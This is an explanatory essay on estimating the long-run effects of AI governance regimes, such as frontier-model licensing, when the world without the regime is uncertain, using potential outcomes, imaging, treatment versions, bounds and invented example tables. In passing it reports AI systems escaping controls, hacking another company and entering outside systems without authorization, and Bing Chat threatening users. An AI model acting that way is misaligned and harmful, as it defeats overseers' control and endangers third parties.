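# Estimating the long-run effects of AI governance regimes when the alternative world is uncertain

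## What it means to estimate a regime's long-run effect

An AI governance regime is a lasting set of rules, institutions and enforcement practices for artificial intelligence, rather than a single decision such as a fine or a blocked product. Estimating its long-run effect means comparing what would happen over several decades if a country or group of countries adopted the regime with what would happen if it did not. Analysts call the second scenario the counterfactual. They make similar comparisons for medicines, flood defences and carbon taxes, and most of the tools come from statistics, economics and climate science.

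Under a licensing regime for frontier AI (the largest and most capable systems), for example, a developer would need government approval before putting a new system into use, roughly as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. Would the world be better off in 2060 with such a regime than without it?

The regimes under discussion in 2026 range from binding law to voluntary commitments. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In the United States, executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is a voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and it creates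 no new legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a licensing regime, under which developers would need approval from a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence before deploying advanced systems. Their bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass Congress.

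### One history and no control group

A medical researcher tests a drug by giving it to 500 patients picked at random, giving another 500 a placebo, and comparing the averages. No patient is in both groups, but the groups are alike enough that the difference between them estimates the drug's effect. Nobody can run such a trial on the world's AI rules. If the United States licenses frontier AI in 2027, no one will be able to observe what 2060 would have been like if it hadn't.

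Comparing jurisdictions seems like the obvious substitute, and it surely works for some questions. At a panel in December 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia argued that the American states, as "laboratories of democracy", can test different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to build on (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A few years of state laws could show, for example, whether companies file the incident reports a law demands, or what compliance costs a small firm.

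For long-run risk the comparison is much weaker, because the jurisdictions influence one another. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes a familiar pattern in which states legislate first and Congress later borrows from their laws. A draft federal bill that the developer Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers is a small example. It would let a court block a model only if there were an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that this resembles a clause in California's SB 53. If Congress takes its threshold from California, Texas under that federal law can no longer serve as an example of a state without California's rules. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that what one unit receives changes the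 outcome of another. The jurisdictions also share the outcome, because a catastrophe that began with a model from a lax state would spread to the strict state next door, and both would record the same result.

Long-run effects also take decades to observe, and even the EU's regime has been enforced for only months. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models to 24 August 2026. The law is still changing, too. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Anyone who waits until 2060 to measure the law's effects will probably be measuring those of a successor to the 2026 version.

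### The effect in symbols

Potential-outcome notation keeps the two histories apart. Let R stand for the regime and Y for the outcome of interest. Y(R) is the value that Y would take if the world adopted R, and Y(not R) is the value it would take if the world did not. An observer only ever sees one of the two. Suppose Y records whether a catastrophe happens by 2060, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The expected effect of the regime is then

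E[Y(R)] − E[Y(not R)]

where E[...] is the probability-weighted mean over all the ways history might go. For a yes-or-no outcome that mean is simply the probability of a yes. If the chance of catastrophe were 3% with some regime and 5% without it, the expected effect would be −2 percentage points, and the minus sign would be good news.

The notation Y(R) is for comparing the same world with and without the regime, not worlds that adopt R with worlds that don't. Governments may well adopt strict rules when they are already frightened, and a world with frightening AI is riskier to begin with. If so, anyone who simply compared adopters with non-adopters would blame the regime for dangers that were there before it.

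The analyst also has to say what Y, the outcome of interest, is. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that federal pre-emption of state AI laws, meaning a federal law that overrides them, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the figure with some scepticism. In this estimate of a regime's effect, Y is the federal budget. Someone whose Y is whether a catastrophe occurs by 2060 could accept the estimate and still oppose pre-emption.

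### Where the uncertainty comes from

Four things make the expected effect uncertain: which alternative would occur, chance, the numbers inside a model, and the choice of the model itself.

Which alternative would occur depends partly on politics, and the answer can change within months. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Democrats then won majorities in both houses in the midterm elections, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judge in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of Congress's effort on AI is still unclear. An analyst who had described "the United States without licensing" in July would have had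 reason to revise that description by December.

Internal variability is the spread among runs (single executions of a model) that use the same policy and the same model of the world but differ in tiny details or luck. Modellers measure it with an ensemble, a set of many runs. For example, Meta acknowledged in 2026 that a testing misconfiguration had given one of its AI models internet access and that the model had hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Had an engineer caught the misconfiguration, events that summer would have been different under the same rules, and perhaps the bill would have been too.

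Parameters are the numbers inside a model whose form everyone accepts for the moment, such as the probability that an inspector spots a dangerous system or the share of developers who would move abroad. CCIA's estimate depends heavily on them. About $561 billion of the $600 billion saving comes from extra tax revenue, which the association's chief economist attributes to faster AI adoption. That figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so assuming a smaller boost would shrink most of the saving.

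Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which equations or mechanisms describe the system. In a model with one country, licensing slows dangerous work and has no other effect. In a model with a second country that continues the work, licensing at home might only hand the lead to developers beyond its reach. The Los Angeles Times calls this prospect one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions, with China as the second country. Sanders replies that the two countries can negotiate, as Reagan and Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons, which adds a bargaining process that neither of the simpler models contains. Changing the parameters of the one-country model can't turn it into the model with a treaty. More runs can estimate a model's average result more precisely, and better data can narrow the range of a parameter, but neither more runs nor narrower parameters will correct a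 model that has the wrong mechanisms.

### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or probabilities. Car insurers rarely face it. They cannot predict who will crash next year, but they can estimate crash rates from the records of millions of past drivers, and their critics would estimate them in much the same way.

Arguments about AI risk lack that common ground. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said in endorsing the Sanders bill that existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), that estimating the probability of a risk from artificial general intelligence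 is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They reject such estimates altogether, so there is no midpoint between their position and Scholz's.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They are nobody's forecast, and their only use is to make the arithmetic of such comparisons visible.

| World | Probability of a catastrophe by 2060 (invented) |
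|---|---|
| Licensing | 10% |
| No licensing: voluntary commitments continue | 15% |
| No licensing: a patchwork of state laws | 13% |
| No licensing: a later and stricter regime after an incident | 8% |
| No licensing: federal pre-emption with no rules | 20% |

Each of the four lower rows is a version, meaning one concrete way "no regime" could turn out. All four are plausible. The White House Accord is a voluntary commitment like those in the first version. Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Saxena discusses in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), are the beginnings of a patchwork. Congress considered pre-emption with no rules in a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, until the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Sanders's bill would be a strict regime after an incident, since his office justifies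 it by citing cases in 2026 in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped controls or entered outside systems without authorization.

Under the 8% estimate, a late regime is safer than an early one, on the assumption that an incident can bring knowledge and political will that a licensing law passed in calmer times would lack. The figure covers the whole period to 2060, so it includes the risk in the years before the stricter rules arrive and the possibility that the "incident" is itself the catastrophe.

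Licensing would also have different versions, from a regulator that refuses applications to one that approves them all, but the example holds the probability under licensing at 10% to keep the table short. The example also gives no weights for the four versions of "no licensing", and without weights there is no single probability to compare with the 10%.

### How much evidence to wait for

If the effect is this hard to estimate, a government might reasonably prefer to wait until it knows more. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and several of the state's members of Congress argued along these lines against SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed, saying that it addressed future risks that nobody had observed. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would not depart from existing regulation until the marginal risks of AI, relative to existing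 computer systems, are understood. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for less, holding that the evidence should meet a high standard if the policy is highly committal. This is sensible, because a regime meant to last for decades can do harm for just as long if it rests on a mistaken model.

Casper and colleagues quote these positions to contest them. They first argue that the existing evidence is a skewed sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in early 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, and subtle or society-wide harms are hard to measure. Unprecedented failures leave no record until they happen; the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. A policy based only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect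 certain risks.

The paper also argues that industries facing regulation have used calls for more proof to delay it. It cites a doctor who in 1965 urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that called the science too uncertain for drastic action on the climate. It adds that five of Bommasani's co-authors did not disclose ties to for-profit companies. This part of the case deserves limited weight. Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous examples because the warnings proved right, and a list of feared harms that never occurred would suggest a different conclusion. Undisclosed interests are a reason to read an argument closely, but they do not refute it.

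Their constructive argument is stronger. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. Limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence. The paper lists fifteen process measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Casper and colleagues answer the objection that these would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones. They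 also respond to the fear that reporting duties would lead to heavier rules, arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

Some of the participants have since shifted their positions. In September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. The FRONTIER Act consists mostly of process rules. It would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review.

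Licensing is a harder case because a government that can refuse approval limits what developers may deploy. That makes it substantive regulation, for which Casper and colleagues allow that weak evidence may justify delay. But while a government delays, it is in one of the possible worlds without licensing and faces whatever risk that world carries. Casado's marginal risk is also a difference between two worlds, and for a catastrophe by 2060, no one can observe that difference in time to use it. The evidence people can get sooner is about intermediate steps, such as how often test environments fail or whether outside auditors find what a company's own staff missed.

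## Defining the effect when "no regime" could mean many worlds

For some policies, the alternative is obvious. In *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, Toulis and Parkes (2015) consider an online advertising platform that might raise the reserve price (the lowest bid it accepts) in its auctions. They define the long-term effect as the platform's revenue when every bidder faces the new rules minus its revenue when every bidder faces the old ones, both measured after bidders have had time to adapt. Adaptation matters because a higher reserve price could raise revenue at first and then lower it as bidders change their bids or leave for another platform. The alternative is to keep the old rules, which the platform wrote and can leave in place for as long as it likes.

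Without a licensing law for frontier AI, companies, states, Congress and foreign governments would all go on making decisions until 2060. Those decisions could lead to any of the four versions of "no licensing" in the invented example: continued voluntary commitments, a patchwork of state laws, a later and stricter regime after an incident, or pre-emption with no rules. The notation Y(not R) suggests a single outcome, so an analyst has to explain which of these worlds it refers to, or how it can refer to several at once.

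### The closest world

Philosophers use "counterfactual" for sentences of the form "if X had happened, Y would have happened". Calling these sentences "would-statements" helps distinguish them from the counterfactual scenario itself. Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) analysed them using possible worlds, which are complete ways that history could go. For Stalnaker, "if the United States had not adopted licensing, there would have been a catastrophe" is true if a catastrophe happens in the closest world without licensing, the one that differs least from the actual world. Lewis let several worlds tie for closest and required a catastrophe in all of them.

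This works well enough over short periods. Suppose Congress passes a licensing law by one vote and a developer applies for approval the following week. In the worlds that differ only in that vote, the developer releases its system without applying, which few people would dispute. By 2060, though, the worlds that began with the changed vote have spread out over all four versions, and a catastrophe happens in some of them but not in others. On Lewis's theory, it is then false that there would have been a catastrophe and also false that there would not have been one. Stalnaker keeps a single closest world but accepts that it can be indeterminate which world that is. If a catastrophe happens in only some of the candidate worlds, it is indeterminate whether there would have been one.

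The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks this problem affects nearly every claim about what would have happened. *Most Counterfactuals are False* begins with a coin that nobody will ever toss. Hájek argues that if the toss would be a matter of chance, it is false that the coin would land heads, because it might land tails.

Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would have happened. In his example, a coin has a 0.999999 chance of heads, and we ask what would have happened if someone had tossed it 100 million times. If a high chance were enough, every toss would have landed heads. But the chance of 100 million heads in a row is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the expected number of tails is 100, so by the same principle at least one toss would have landed tails, which is a contradiction.

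Policy analysts can make this mistake too. Suppose voluntary commitments have a 97% chance of surviving each year (another invented figure). Survival is by far the most likely outcome in every year, so an analyst who projects the most likely outcome year by year will describe a baseline in which the commitments last from 2027 to 2060. But the chance that they survive all 33 years is about 37%.

Hájek's other argument, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), applies even if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance. He asks what would have followed if you had gone to the pub instead of helping an old lady across the street. The condition doesn't specify the millisecond when you would have arrived, and tiny differences in timing change which children people conceive, and so who is alive in later centuries. "If Congress had not adopted licensing" is even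 vaguer. It covers a failed vote, a presidential veto and a bill that nobody wrote, and these would leave different politicians in office and different public expectations.

Many philosophers resist the conclusion that ordinary would-statements are mostly false, since it would also make "if I dropped this cup, it would fall" false. *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* (Stefánsson, 2017) avoids it by positing primitive modal facts, basic facts that make would-statements true. Hájek objects that such facts would be mysterious. No event ever settles a claim about a coin that nobody tosses, whereas a prediction about a tossed coin is settled when it lands. The dispute matters less than it might seem for estimating a regime's effect. Nobody could observe a primitive fact about what 2060 would be like without licensing, so an analyst who believed in such facts would still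 have to spread probability over the candidates.

Closeness has another defect, which is worse for the study of catastrophes. Hájek imagines a coin connected to a machine that will destroy the world if the coin lands tails and do nothing if it lands heads. Nobody tosses the coin. A world where someone tosses it and life goes on resembles the actual world far more than a world in ruins does, so a theory based on resemblance implies that the coin would have landed heads if tossed. Lewis had answered an older objection of this type, about Richard Nixon pressing the nuclear button, by holding that approximate resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing. Hájek replies that it had better count for nothing, because giving it any weight at all would make the heads world closer. Anyone who uses the future most like the present as the baseline will tend to leave out the catastrophes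 that were the reason for doing the study.

### Sharing probability among several worlds

Lewis also proposed a method, called imaging, for working out how probable something would be under a supposition. Wolfgang Schwarz introduces it with the question of how likely it is that some banks would have gone bankrupt if the government had not bailed them out. In Lewis's original version, the analyst takes each world in which the government did bail out the banks and moves all its probability to the closest world in which it did not. A more general version, which Schwarz credits to Peter Gärdenfors, the author of *Imaging and conditionalization*, lets the analyst divide a world's probability among several others. With A standing for "the world does not adopt the regime", the new probabilities are

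P_A(w′) = Σ_w P(w) · s(w, w′)

Here w and w′ are possible worlds, P(w) is the probability of w before the supposition, and Σ_w means "add up over every world w". The term s(w, w′) is the share of w's probability that moves to w′. For each w the shares add up to 1, and they go only to those worlds closest to w in which A is true. A world in which A is already true keeps everything it has, so no probability appears or disappears. The baseline mean is then

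E_A[Y] = Σ_w′ P_A(w′) · Y(w′)

which is the outcome in each world without the regime, weighted by that world's new probability. This supplies a meaning for E[Y(not R)] without a unique alternative. If the closest neighbours of a world with licensing belong to four different versions, its probability goes to all four.

Imaging can lead to the opposite conclusion from ordinary conditional probability. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or calm, and governments are more likely to adopt licensing when it is alarming. The numbers in this table are invented.

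| State of AI | Chance that governments adopt licensing | Risk with licensing | Risk without licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 80% | 16% | 20% |
| Calm | 20% | 4% | 7% |

Licensing lowers the risk in both rows. But worlds with licensing are mostly alarming, so the conditional probability of a catastrophe given licensing is 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 4% = 13.6%. Given no licensing, it is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 7% = 9.6%. Comparing these probabilities, licensing seems to add 4 points of risk. Imaging moves each alarming world with licensing to an alarming world without it, and each calm world to a calm one. The two states stay equally likely, so the risk is 13.5% without licensing and 10% with it, an effect of −3.5 points.

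Hájek prefers conditional probabilities because he wants to do without closest worlds. He weights each outcome by its objective chance, at the time of the decision, given the action. In the example this gives the same result as imaging, because AI is already either alarming or calm when governments decide, so the comparison stays within one row. He also offers a version that uses a person's credences, or degrees of belief. That version needs more care, because an analyst who does not know which row the world is in, and who treats the adoption of licensing as a sign of alarm, will get the misleading +4.

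The weak point of imaging is that it doesn't settle how much probability each alternative world should receive. Lewis uses closeness to determine which worlds may receive probability, and the doomsday coin is a reason not to judge closeness by resemblance alone. Gärdenfors's generalisation allows a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among the four versions as readily as one of 5, 10, 80 and 5 percent, so an analyst has to defend the choice with evidence about politics.

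### Versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists ran into the same difficulty. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, asked what it means to estimate the deaths that obesity causes. The estimate compares obese people with what would have happened to them at a lower body weight. But people can lose weight by exercising, eating less, having surgery or taking up smoking, and someone who reaches a given weight by smoking will not have the life expectancy of someone who reaches it by exercising. The outcome at a lower weight is therefore ill-defined until the researcher specifies an intervention. Hernán and Taubman advised describing the intervention in enough detail that any remaining vagueness doesn't affect the outcome.

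Potential-outcome notation can hide this problem, because anyone who writes down Y(not R) has assumed that it has a value. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Causal modelling without introducing counterfactuals or abstract distributions*, give the example of economists who ask what a soldier would have earned without joining the army. They doubt that this question has a precise answer, or even a precise probability distribution over answers. The soldier might have gone to university, taken over a shop or been unemployed.

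Tyler VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, showed that a researcher can still define an average effect, provided that it is relative to a distribution over the versions. In the notation used here, and leaving out background characteristics,

E[Y(not R)] = Σ_k p(k) · E[Y(not R, k)]

where k is a version of "no regime", p(k) is its weight, and E[Y(not R, k)] is the mean outcome when that version occurs. In a medical study the weights can come from the data. If 30% of the patients who lost weight did so by dieting, then dieting gets a weight of 0.3, and the resulting estimate describes a hypothetical programme that assigns methods of weight loss at random in the proportions the study found. A different population with different habits would have a different effect, even if every method worked equally well in both. (The full version does this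 separately for patients with different background characteristics, such as age.)

The formula also applies to AI governance, but there are no data from which to estimate the weights p(k), because nobody can observe many worlds without licensing and count how many ended with voluntary commitments. The weights have to come from judgement, a model of politics or forecasters.

Judea Pearl, who developed the structural-equation approach to causation, disagreed about obesity in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018). In his framework, a model has one equation for each variable. To find the effect of obesity, the analyst removes the equation that determines obesity, sets obesity to a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. The effect is well-defined within the model even if no doctor can set a patient's weight directly. Pearl also thinks the effect is useful to know,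 because real interventions act partly through weight and partly through side effects, and knowing the part due to weight helps to predict the total.

His reply helps separate the ways of not adopting licensing from what happens afterwards, a distinction the word "version" can blur. A veto and a failed vote are different ways of not adopting licensing in 2027. A strict regime that follows an incident in 2035 is a later development, caused by the lack of licensing or at least occurring without it. In a model of Pearl's kind, the analyst would set "licensing law in 2027" to "no" and use the equations for elections, incidents and lobbying to work out the rest. The weights on the four versions would then be results of the model, and readers could dispute the equations behind them.

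This is probably the best way to choose weights when a credible model exists, but the weights remain just as uncertain. The model must include an equation for how Congress reacts to an incident, and that equation will be about as contentious as the 20% or 80% it replaces. Hernán and Taubman's advice also still applies to the starting point, because setting "licensing law" to "no" doesn't specify whether Congress merely fails to act or pre-empts the states in the same session.

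### The calculation with weights

The next table applies two sets of weights to the risks in the example; the weights, like the risks, are invented. The risk under licensing is still 10%. One set of weights belongs to an analyst who doubts that an incident would lead to strict rules, and the other to one who is fairly sure it would. Each contribution is the risk times the weight, in percentage points.

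| Version of "no licensing" | Risk by 2060 | Weight if late rules are unlikely | Contribution | Weight if late rules are likely | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments continue | 15% | 0.4 | 6.0 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Patchwork of state laws | 13% | 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Later and stricter regime | 8% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Pre-emption with no rules | 20% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
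| **Baseline risk** | | | **13.5%** | | **9.45%** |
| **Effect of licensing** | | | **−3.5 points** | | **+0.55 points** |

The two analysts agree about how dangerous each world is, and that licensing is safer than three of the four alternatives. One concludes that licensing lowers the risk of a catastrophe and the other that it slightly raises it, only because they disagree about how Congress would behave after an incident. More research on the technical safety of AI systems would not settle this disagreement unless it also changed the risks in the table.

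If the other three versions keep the proportions 4 to 3 to 1, as in the first set of weights, their average risk is 14.875%. Giving the later and stricter regime weight q makes the baseline risk 8q + 14.875(1 − q) percent, which equals the 10% risk under licensing when q is about 0.71. Licensing therefore lowers the risk only if q is below about 0.71, and raises it if q is higher. This threshold is more useful than either of the two effects for readers who distrust precise weights, because they only have to decide whether a strict response is more or less than 71% likely.

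Some kinds of uncertainty don't change the sign of an effect. If AI were twice as dangerous as the table assumes, every risk would double and the effects would be −7 and +1.1 points. Hájek makes a similar point about everyday choices, where we can often be surer of a comparison than of the quantities compared. We know that leaving after the rush hour shortens the expected drive and that more salt raises expected blood pressure, though we may have little idea of the actual values. Uncertainty about the weights on the versions can change the sign, because shifting the weights changes the baseline but not the figure for licensing.

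### Bounds without weights

Analysts who refuse to give weights can still bound the effect of licensing. Whatever the weights are, the baseline lies between 8% (the safest version) and 20% (the most dangerous), so the effect lies between 10 − 20 = −10 points and 10 − 8 = +2 points.

The economist Charles Manski began developing this approach, called partial identification, around 1990. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow its value to a range without determining it exactly. Manski begins with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, reports the range they leave, and then adds stronger assumptions one at a time, so that readers can stop where they no longer believe them. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that fewer people have reason to trust, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

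The same steps apply to the invented example. If an analyst accepts only the 10% risk under licensing, the baseline risk could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the effect could be anything from −90 to +10 points. Accepting the risks in the four alternative worlds as well narrows the effect to between −10 and +2 points. Suppose the analyst also accepts that pre-emption with no rules has a weight of at most 0.1 and the later regime a weight of at most 0.5. The highest possible baseline is then 15.5%, with a weight of 0.1 on pre-emption and 0.9 on voluntary commitments. The lowest is 10.5%, with 0.5 on the later regime and 0.5 on the patchwork. The effect is therefore between −5.5 and −0.5 points, so licensing lowers the risk for any weights within those limits.

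That last conclusion holds even without the cap on pre-emption. The safest version other than the later regime has a risk of 13%, so if the later regime has weight q, the baseline risk is at least 8q + 13(1 − q) percent. This is above 10% whenever q is below 0.6. People can therefore agree that licensing helps as long as they all think a strict later regime is less than 60% likely, even if they disagree about the probabilities of the other versions.

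A range like −10 to +2 is not a confidence interval. It gives no reason to think that the true effect is probably near the midpoint of −4, or that the effect is probably negative because most of the range is. Anyone who draws either conclusion is assuming equal weights without defending them.

Licensing also has more than one version. The 10% could be the average of a 6% risk with a well-staffed regulator and a 14% risk with one that approves every application, if the two are equally likely. Someone who thought the second regulator three times as likely as the first would put the risk under licensing at 12%, and the effect against the 13.5% baseline would shrink from −3.5 to −1.5 points. Without weights on the versions of licensing or of "no regime", the effect ranges from 6 − 20 = −14 points to 14 − 8 = +6 points. Advocates of a regime tend to compare its best version with the average alternative,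 and opponents can do the reverse. Readers can see when either side does this if the versions of both are written out.

### Not knowing the alternative, and there being nothing to know

The weights so far have covered two different situations. Stalnaker separated them with a pair of stories, which Hájek retells. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but a thief takes it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is certain that it landed heads, and Tweedledum is certain that it landed tails. Neither has grounds for his certainty, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before anyone tosses it, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little reason to say that either is right in this case, and Hájek holds that both are wrong.

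The stolen coin is a case of ignorance because the thief could reveal the fact. There may be no such fact about the coin that nobody tossed, so that case is one of indeterminacy. The probability of heads is one half in both cases, so an expected value is the same.

The difference matters when someone proposes to gather more evidence. Some of what an analyst doesn't know about a world without licensing could still be discovered. A president may have privately decided to veto any state-level compromise, and a company may have already planned to abandon its voluntary commitments. A historian in 2060 could find both facts in an archive and revise the weights. But no archive will contain the result of a 2040 election that was never held, between candidates who never entered politics in the actual world. Archival evidence can therefore make an estimate of licensing's long-run effect more precise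 only up to a point. It is hard to know in advance how much of the spread in the weights will remain, but over three decades of politics it seems likely to be a lot.

Philosophers disagree about whether such indeterminacy exists. Stefánsson holds that there are primitive facts about what would have happened. Khoo rejects such facts in *No fact of the middle*, arguing that if there were facts about how an unflipped coin would have landed, nobody could know them, so people would be unsure whether regret is fitting in cases where they clearly know that it is.

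### What to do when there is no fact

*Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* (Hare, 2011) starts from the familiar distinction between what you subjectively ought to do and what you objectively ought to do. If a respectable doctor gives you pills that are, unknown to you, poisonous, you subjectively ought to take them and objectively ought to throw them away. Hare then divides the objective "ought" into what an omniscient, rational being with appropriate interests would want you to do and what there is most reason to do. He argues that the two can require different actions.

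The relevant cases are those where even an omniscient being would not know what the alternative would have led to. Hare's example, which Hájek quotes, is a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sectors, where the result depends on the exact force of the spin. If you did not spin it, there is no fact about whether you would have got red, because "if you had spun the wheel" does not specify a force.

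In the invented example, the two senses could diverge for a government. Suppose that it adopts licensing, that the first set of weights is correct, and that a catastrophe happens anyway in 2055. An omniscient being would know that history with licensing ends in catastrophe. There is no fact about how history without licensing would have ended, so the being would know only that the chance of a catastrophe would have been 13.5%. It would want the government to reject licensing, because a 13.5% chance of a catastrophe is better than a certain one. Yet the government had most reason to adopt licensing, because the chance of a catastrophe was 10% with it and 13.5% without it. If no catastrophe had happened, the same being would have approved of licensing, even under the second set of weights, where licensing raises the risk.

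Expected effects survive this as a guide to what there is most reason to do. They do not need a fact about what would have happened, only probabilities for what might. Hájek has a good example of why that is enough. A psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin. It is not true that billions would die if he did, and it is not true that they would all live, so someone who evaluates the act only by what *would* happen has trouble explaining how wrong it is. The expected value includes the one-half chance that billions die. Hájek adds that chances are usually less sensitive to detail than outcomes are. A government can choose to adopt licensing, but it can't choose the precise second of the signature or everything that might follow from it, and its inability to do so should make little difference to the chances. (Whether anyone can have a view about the remote effects at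 all is a further problem, which philosophers call cluelessness.)

It is harder to judge after the event whether a regime prevented a catastrophe. Suppose the first set of weights is right, licensing is in force, and 2060 arrives without a catastrophe. A supporter might claim that licensing prevented one, but the expected effect of −3.5 points is consistent with very different accounts of what licensing does. It might avert a catastrophe in 3.5% of possible histories and cause none. It might also avert one in 13.5% of them and cause one in another 10%, for instance by driving development to places with weaker security. Under both accounts, the probability of catastrophe is 10% with licensing and 13.5% without. To choose between them, the analyst would need to know how often licensing changes the outcome in each direction, which requires comparing the outcomes with and without licensing in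 the same history. Nobody ever observes both.

Statisticians have argued about this pairing for decades. As Höltgen and Williamson recount, Philip Dawid criticised the assumption of a joint distribution over outcomes that exclude each other, and in 2000 he called the counterfactual approach to causal inference essentially metaphysical. Donald Rubin and James Robins replied that the approach is useful, but did not dispute that it has conceptual problems. Höltgen and Williamson propose to drop the pairing and predict the average outcome under each treatment separately, using assumptions that researchers can test on the people who receive that treatment. A planner can choose between policies just as well this way, because the choice depends on the outcomes under each policy and not on who would have gained from the switch. However, the method needs repeated cases. It could help predict how many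 incident reports a disclosure rule will produce across hundreds of companies, but global licensing can be tried in only one world.

The remaining problem for expected effects is that the probabilities might be indeterminate. Hájek assumes that objective chances exist for any proposition of interest, and he acknowledges that Mikayla Kelley and Daniel Nolan have questioned this. The assumption is easier to accept for coins and radioactive atoms than for the proposition that a patchwork of state laws will still be in place in 2060. He also allows that a rational person's credences can be imprecise, covering a range instead of a single number. Expected values then become ranges too, and if they overlap, it may be indeterminate which option is better. In the invented example, the 10% for licensing falls inside the 8% to 20% range for the baseline. A government that can rule out a weight of 0.6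 or more on the later regime still has a determinate reason to adopt licensing. A government that can't rule this out has no single expected effect to act on and must choose by a rule that doesn't need one.

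## How governments and climate researchers choose a baseline

A ministry that proposes a new rule usually has to publish an assessment of the rule's effects. Its analysts have to describe at least one scenario without the rule and compare every option with it. Governments have written guidance on how to choose this baseline. Climate researchers face the same choice when they estimate how much a policy would cut emissions, or how much warming contributed to a heatwave.

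### Static and moving baselines

A static baseline holds present conditions constant. A moving baseline keeps today's policies but lets the economy, technology and population change. Some moving baselines also include policies that governments are likely to adopt anyway.

In its *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), the European Commission tells analysts to compare a policy's results with what would happen in the same future year without it, rather than with today. Its example is a policy that makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If the total distance driven stays constant, emissions fall by about 10%. If the distance grows by 20%, emissions that start at 100 would reach 120 without the policy and 108 with it. The policy would then seem to have raised emissions by 8 compared with today, although it cut them by 12 compared with the same year without it.

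The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because the systems of 2050 will probably be far more capable than those of 2026. The next table continues the invented example. The risk under licensing is still 10%, and the 6% is a new invented figure for a world in which AI stops improving.

| Baseline | What the analyst assumes | Risk by 2060 (invented) | Apparent effect of licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
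| Static | Today's AI systems and today's rules | 6% | +4 points |
| Moving, current policies | AI improves and voluntary commitments continue | 15% | −5 points |
| Moving, likely policies included | AI improves and politics takes its course, with the first set of weights | 13.5% | −3.5 points |

With a static baseline, the estimated effect of licensing includes dangers that come from better AI. A baseline that assumes current policies continue corrects this, but the estimate then includes some risk reduction that state laws or a later regime would have achieved without licensing.

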